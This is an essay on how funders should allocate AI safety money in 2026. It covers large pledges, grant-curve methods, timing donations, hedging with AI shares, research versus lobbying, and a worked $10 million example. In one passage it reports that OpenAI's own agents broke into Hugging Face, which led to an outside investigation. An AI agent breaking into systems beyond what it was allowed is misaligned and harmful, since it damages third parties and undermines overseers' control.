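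The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, shows that a funder's grants can be much smaller than its holdings. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and it gave away about $41 million that year. It pledged $1 billion in grants over the year from March 2026, and had earlier pledged $25 billion with no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

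Only a small part of this money is for safety research. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announce more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists $50 million for 163 local nonprofits. The part closest to safety is the AI resilience programme, whose head, Zaremba, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants. That sum also has to cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so an even split would leave about $33 million for the safety of AI models. That would still be a big increase on the two safety grants in 2024 mentioned in Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), which together came to less than $2 million.

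A smaller funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, mostly advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It recommended $34.3 million in grants in 2025. For 2026, it planned for $20 million to $40 million, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

| Funder | Amount | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion | Pledged | Any cause |
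| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Promised, with no time frame | Health and AI resilience |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | More than $130 million | In preparation during 2026 | Four areas, including model safety |
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | More than $140 million | Granted in 2025 | Safety research and training |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million | Recommended in 2025 | Mostly AI safety; $9.7 million depends on matching gifts |

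### Giving before the windfall

If much more money is coming, a donor may do more good by giving before it arrives. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a pandemic detection project, made this case in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), a year before Anthropic's listing. He imagines having $200,000 to give to his favourite charity, which will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. He can give it all now or split it evenly between the two years.

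Suppose returns are logarithmic in each year's budget. With money in millions, the gains from his gift are:

- All now: ln(1.2/1) = 0.182
- Split: ln(1.1/1) + ln(10.1/10) = 0.095 + 0.010 = 0.105

Giving everything now does about 73% more good. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 9% but next year's by only 1%. The next table shows the same comparison for other values of η, with the good done by giving everything now set to 100.

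| η | All now | Split | All next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.375 | 100 | 73 | 44 |
| 1 | 100 | 58 | 11 |
| 2 | 100 | 55 | 1 |

Kaufman puts more weight on the charity's need for steady growth than on the curve. A group that has spent $1 million a year can't spend ten times as much effectively until it has hired managers and trained staff, and early donations pay for that. If that's right, money given now also makes next year's $10 million more useful, and the table understates the case for giving early.

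The windfall may not come. In December 2025 one commenter put the chance that Anthropic would never list its shares at 50%. That is no longer in doubt, but another commenter's objection still applies, that few people under 40 who suddenly become rich give away millions, whatever they intended before. If the $10 million never arrives and next year's budget is $1 million again, splitting the gift is slightly better than giving it all now (0.191 against 0.182). The difference is so small that Kaufman should still give everything now unless the chance of the windfall is below about 10%.

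He would need to be much surer of the windfall if the alternative were a slump. Suppose that without the windfall, the charity's other donors also lose money and next year's budget falls to $500,000. Money kept back would then be very valuable, so giving everything now is better only if the chance of the windfall is above 55%. This is the more realistic worry for AI safety, because a fall in AI share prices would reduce both the new donations and some of the existing ones.

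Better projects may also appear later. They would have to be nearly nine times as good to justify saving the second $100,000 in Kaufman's example, but a donor whose favourite field is growing by 50% rather than tenfold would need a much smaller improvement. A third commenter doubted that such a large jump would happen, because big funders who see it coming should spend more beforehand. Coefficient Giving is doing so, which weakens Kaufman's reason to hurry. KSL quotes Berger as wanting to "spend faster" in response to the new wealth.

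The argument also applies only to work that the new donors will want to fund. It gives someone who supports research on how AI models work internally a reason to donate before spring 2027, but not someone who supports a campaign to halt AI development, since Anthropic's shareholders are unlikely to give such a campaign much money.

### Depending on AI shares

In early 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the co-founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. By November the same pledge was worth three times as much, and its value could fall just as fast. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. One example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought it in to investigate after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face,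 a site for sharing AI models.

This dependence is less dangerous than the one on FTX in one respect. Kaufman told Transformer that even if the whole industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations from honestly earned shares. But as with FTX, funders of the same cause would all lose money at once.

The usual remedy is to diversify by holding assets whose prices don't move together, so that no single crash wipes out most of the money. Trammell advises small donors to offset what the others hold, so if the large donors own mostly AI shares and can't sell, the rest can help by owning none.

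Mission hedging is a different strategy that can lead a funder to do the opposite. A mission hedger holds assets that pay most when the problem she works on is worst, because that is when each dollar does the most good. For example, a charity that fights climate change might buy shares in oil companies. If oil use grows faster than expected, the charity will need more money, and its shares will be worth more. By the same reasoning, a funder of AI safety might buy shares in AI companies. If AI advances quickly, the danger comes sooner and the shares rise sharply, so she has more money when she needs it. She loses money if progress stalls, but she also needs less of it then.

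An example shows when each strategy is right. Suppose η is 1 and AI shares are equally likely to rise or fall by 50%, so their average return is zero. Other funders start with $1 billion. A small donor compares a dollar kept in cash with a dollar invested in AI shares. Each cell gives the average good that the dollar does.

| | Other funders hold cash | Other funders hold AI shares |
|---|---|---|
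| Safety work matters equally in a boom and a slump | Cash 1.00, shares 1.00 | Cash 1.33, shares 1.00 |
| Safety work matters three times as much in a boom | Cash 1.00, shares 1.25 | Cash 1.00, shares 1.00 |

In the top right cell, the other funders are three times as rich in a boom as in a slump, so a dollar does three times as much good in the slump and the donor should keep cash. In the bottom left, no other funder has hedged, and she should buy the shares. The two effects cancel in the bottom right. In general, if the other funders' money is k times as large in a boom as in a slump, AI shares are the better choice when the need for safety work grows by a factor of more than k^η. If funding triples, that threshold is about 1.5 when η is 0.375, 3 when η is 1 and 9 when η is 2.

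Hedging and diversifying lead to the same investments when a cause's funders own little of the asset that would hedge it. Climate charities rarely own oil shares, so buying some both hedges and diversifies. The two strategies conflict in AI safety because the likely donors already have a huge amount invested in AI shares, which are the hedge. An outside donor should then probably keep her safety money out of AI shares, unless she thinks fast progress would make safety work several times more valuable. Fast progress might instead make it less valuable, because research takes time, and a funder who becomes rich a few months before a dangerous system appears may find little useful work left to fund. In the very worst cases, such as a disaster that leads governments to close the AI companies, the shares would be worthless too.

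Owning the shares also gives a funder a stake in the companies her grantees criticise. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose money supports Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Transformer notes that Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has written that Anthropic's employees could be major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might do the reviewing.

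### Drawing the curve for each grant

Few funders write down how fast they think returns fall, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires it. In the 2025 round, twelve evaluators each drew a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). They revised the curves after discussing them. Tallinn drew similar curves for the evaluators to decide how much of his money each should direct.

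In an earlier round, an evaluator drew a curve for each applicant by choosing three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends between those points. Software then gave out her share of the money $1,000 at a time, always to the applicant whose next dollar she valued most.

Suppose she directs $300,000 and draws a straight line for each of two applicants, showing how the value of the next dollar falls as funding rises. Applicant A's line starts at 10 and reaches zero at $400,000, and Applicant B's starts at 6 and reaches zero at $600,000. The software gives A the first $160,000, at which point A's next dollar is also worth 6. It then splits the remaining $140,000 between them, so that A ends with $200,000 and B with $100,000, and the next dollar to either is worth 5. This method follows the rule for dividing money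 among risks and makes the guesses explicit.

The method gives applicants an unwelcome reason to ask for a lot. If A persuades the evaluator that it could use $800,000, its line falls half as steeply and it gets the whole $300,000, although its first dollar is worth no more than before.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process also lets one enthusiastic evaluator direct money to a group that most evaluators would pass over. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to advanced AI development, got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from one panel of three evaluators and nothing from another. To balance this, the fund adds a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves. The institute got nothing from this average, while FAR.AI, a technical research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from it. Under the fund's rules, the donor makes the final decision.

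The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) used the same curves to simulate a larger budget. With an extra $5 million, SecureBio, a biosecurity group, would have received $780,000 more, and a further $10 million would have added only $170,000. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $220,000 more from the first $5 million and another $990,000 from the next $10 million. The evaluators apparently thought that SecureBio would run out of its best uses for money sooner than METR would. These are opinions about future spending that nobody has yet checked against results.

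### Long shots and grants that could do harm

A risk-neutral funder will back a research idea that is unlikely to work if its expected value is high enough, but she can often improve the odds by paying for a test first.

Suppose an agenda costs $2 million and has a 5% chance of doing 100 units of good. It does 5 units on average, while an established group would do 6 with the same money. But spending the first $200,000 on a pilot might show which agendas are hopeless. If the pilot always looks promising for an agenda that would work, and looks promising 20% of the time for one that wouldn't, the funder will spend the remaining $1.8 million in 24% of cases, and the agenda will succeed in 21% of those. She then spends $632,000 on average and still gets the 5 units, or about 8 units per million dollars against the established group's 3. Long shots are therefore most attractive when failure shows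 early, and least attractive when the funder must pay the whole cost before learning anything or when nobody would recognise and use a success.

Safety grants can also make things worse. Research that makes models follow instructions better also makes them sell better, which may speed up the race to build more powerful ones. Publishing a method of attack helps attackers, and a weak safety test may reassure a government that should be worried. A risk-neutral funder subtracts the expected harm from the expected benefit and funds whatever is still worthwhile. A donor who dislikes causing harm herself wants the expected benefit to exceed the expected harm by a far larger margin.

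A funder needs a different decision procedure for grants that might do harm, whatever her attitude to risk. If a harmful project applies to twelve evaluators and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 72% chance that at least one will want to fund it. If at least three have to agree, the chance that it gets funded falls to 11%. Projects that could hurt other people should therefore need support from several evaluators, while one should be enough for a long shot that can only waste money.

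### Research or advocacy

People disagreed in 2026 about whether technical research still needed small donors. *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that it doesn't, because research groups already receive tens of millions of dollars each. MATS, a research fellowship, got nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving, and FAR.AI raised more than $30 million. The largest AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent more than $100 million. The essay adds that companies can ignore a safety method unless a law requires it.

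American tax law explains part of the imbalance. Donors can deduct gifts to an ordinary charity, or 501(c)(3), but the charity can do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but donors can't deduct their gifts to it. Many foundations can't easily fund 501(c)(4)s, and others worry that doing so would hurt their reputations. For a donor with an income of $5 million, a $1 million gift to a research charity costs $658,750 after tax. For the same cost, she could give a lobbying group only $658,750, so lobbying has to do at least 1.52 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

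The essay counted three policy grants among the 158 grants that Coefficient Giving's AI programme made in 2025, but a commenter named five more, each over $1 million. The author replied that all five went to 501(c)(3) groups. Another commenter thought tax status mattered less than whether a group did research or advocacy, since most advocacy charities were short of money too.

The case that lobbying is neglected is fairly strong, but a gap in spending doesn't show how much an extra dollar would achieve. A small campaign against a well-funded industry may be on the flat early part of an S-shaped curve, where extra money has little effect. Advocacy can also backfire. According to the essay, Bankman-Fried's support probably hurt one congressional candidate. And not all advocacy is short of money, since Anthropic gave $20 million to one of the groups the essay recommends.

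The claim that research is saturated is weaker. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, and its staff judged that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. The team had grown from one grant investigator to three, which suggests that it had been short of people to find and assess projects. A funder judging its own grants may be too generous, but if grants can triple without an obvious fall in quality, the field isn't saturated. A small donor without time to investigate may still do more good by funding advocacy, because large funders can fund the good research projects but not the lobbying.

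The new wealth will probably widen the difference. According to Transformer, groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, are unlikely to get much money from the sale of Anthropic's shares. Research budgets may therefore jump after spring 2027 while these groups' budgets don't.

### One decision about $10 million

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend on AI safety in December 2026, and three ways to spend it. The numbers that follow are invented, and the catastrophe would kill everyone.

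An established research group has a 50% chance of producing results that lower the risk by 1 in 500,000. A speculative agenda has a 2% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 0.4% chance of speeding up dangerous AI, which would raise the risk by the same amount. A funder could also wait a year and then fund the established group. By then, total funding for the field has a 60% chance of having tripled, a 30% chance of being unchanged and a 10% chance of having halved. With logarithmic returns, a grant made then does 70% as much good on average as one made now.

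The first four rows of the table show each option's value, measured in chances in ten million of preventing the catastrophe and weighted according to each view. The last row shows each option's value to Americans at $10 million per life.

| View | Established group | Speculative agenda | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutrality about the good done | 10 | 16 | 7 |
| Risk aversion about outcomes, r(p) = p² | 19 | 30 | 13 |
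| Difference-making risk aversion, 3% threshold | 0.13 | −4.9 | 0.08 |
| Ambiguity aversion, α = 0.8 | 7 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Public cost-benefit analysis | $3.3 billion | $5.3 billion | $2.3 billion |

If the foundation is risk-neutral, it should fund the agenda. Waiting would be better only if next year's projects were 2.3 times as good as the ones assumed here.

*Diminishing returns.* So far we have assumed that the foundation gives the whole $10 million to one option. Suppose instead that it can split the money, that the established group already has $40 million and the agenda only $1 million, and that returns to each are logarithmic. The foundation does best by giving about $5.6 million to the agenda and $4.4 million to the group, which raises the total from 16 to 17.3. A funder who assumed linear returns would give the agenda everything.

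A foundation that is risk averse about outcomes makes the same choice as a risk-neutral one. If humanity's chance of survival is 95%, the function p² multiplies the value of every option by 1.9, so the risk-averse foundation is keener to fund AI safety overall. The agenda's possible harm gets no extra weight, because only the net change in humanity's chance of survival matters.

The donor who wants to have made a difference ranks the agenda below doing nothing, because the agenda might cause the catastrophe. She prefers funding the established group to waiting, but she would choose malaria nets over both if she could give outside AI safety. At $4,000 per life, $10 million of nets saves 2,500 people. The established group saves 8,000 on average, but she discounts that to the equivalent of about 105.

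The ambiguity-averse row requires a range of values for each option. Suppose the agenda's net value could be anywhere from −8 to 40 and the established group's anywhere from 5 to 15, with waiting worth 70% as much as the group. If α is the weight a funder puts on the worst case, the agenda is worth 40 − 48α and the group 15 − 10α, so any funder with an α above about 0.66 picks the group.

For a government, all three options are worth hundreds of times their cost. It should fund both the group and the agenda now, because $10 million is too little to make them compete for money. These conclusions depend on how much risk the money removes. On Jones's baseline curve, $10 million of safety spending would be worth only about $4 million to Americans, so it would fail a cost-benefit test.

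Even for a risk-neutral foundation, a small change in the estimates could change the ranking of the first two options. If the agenda's chance of working is 1.4% rather than 2%, it is no better than the established group. Nobody can estimate such a small chance that precisely, so the foundation might spend a few hundred thousand dollars on a pilot before it commits the rest.
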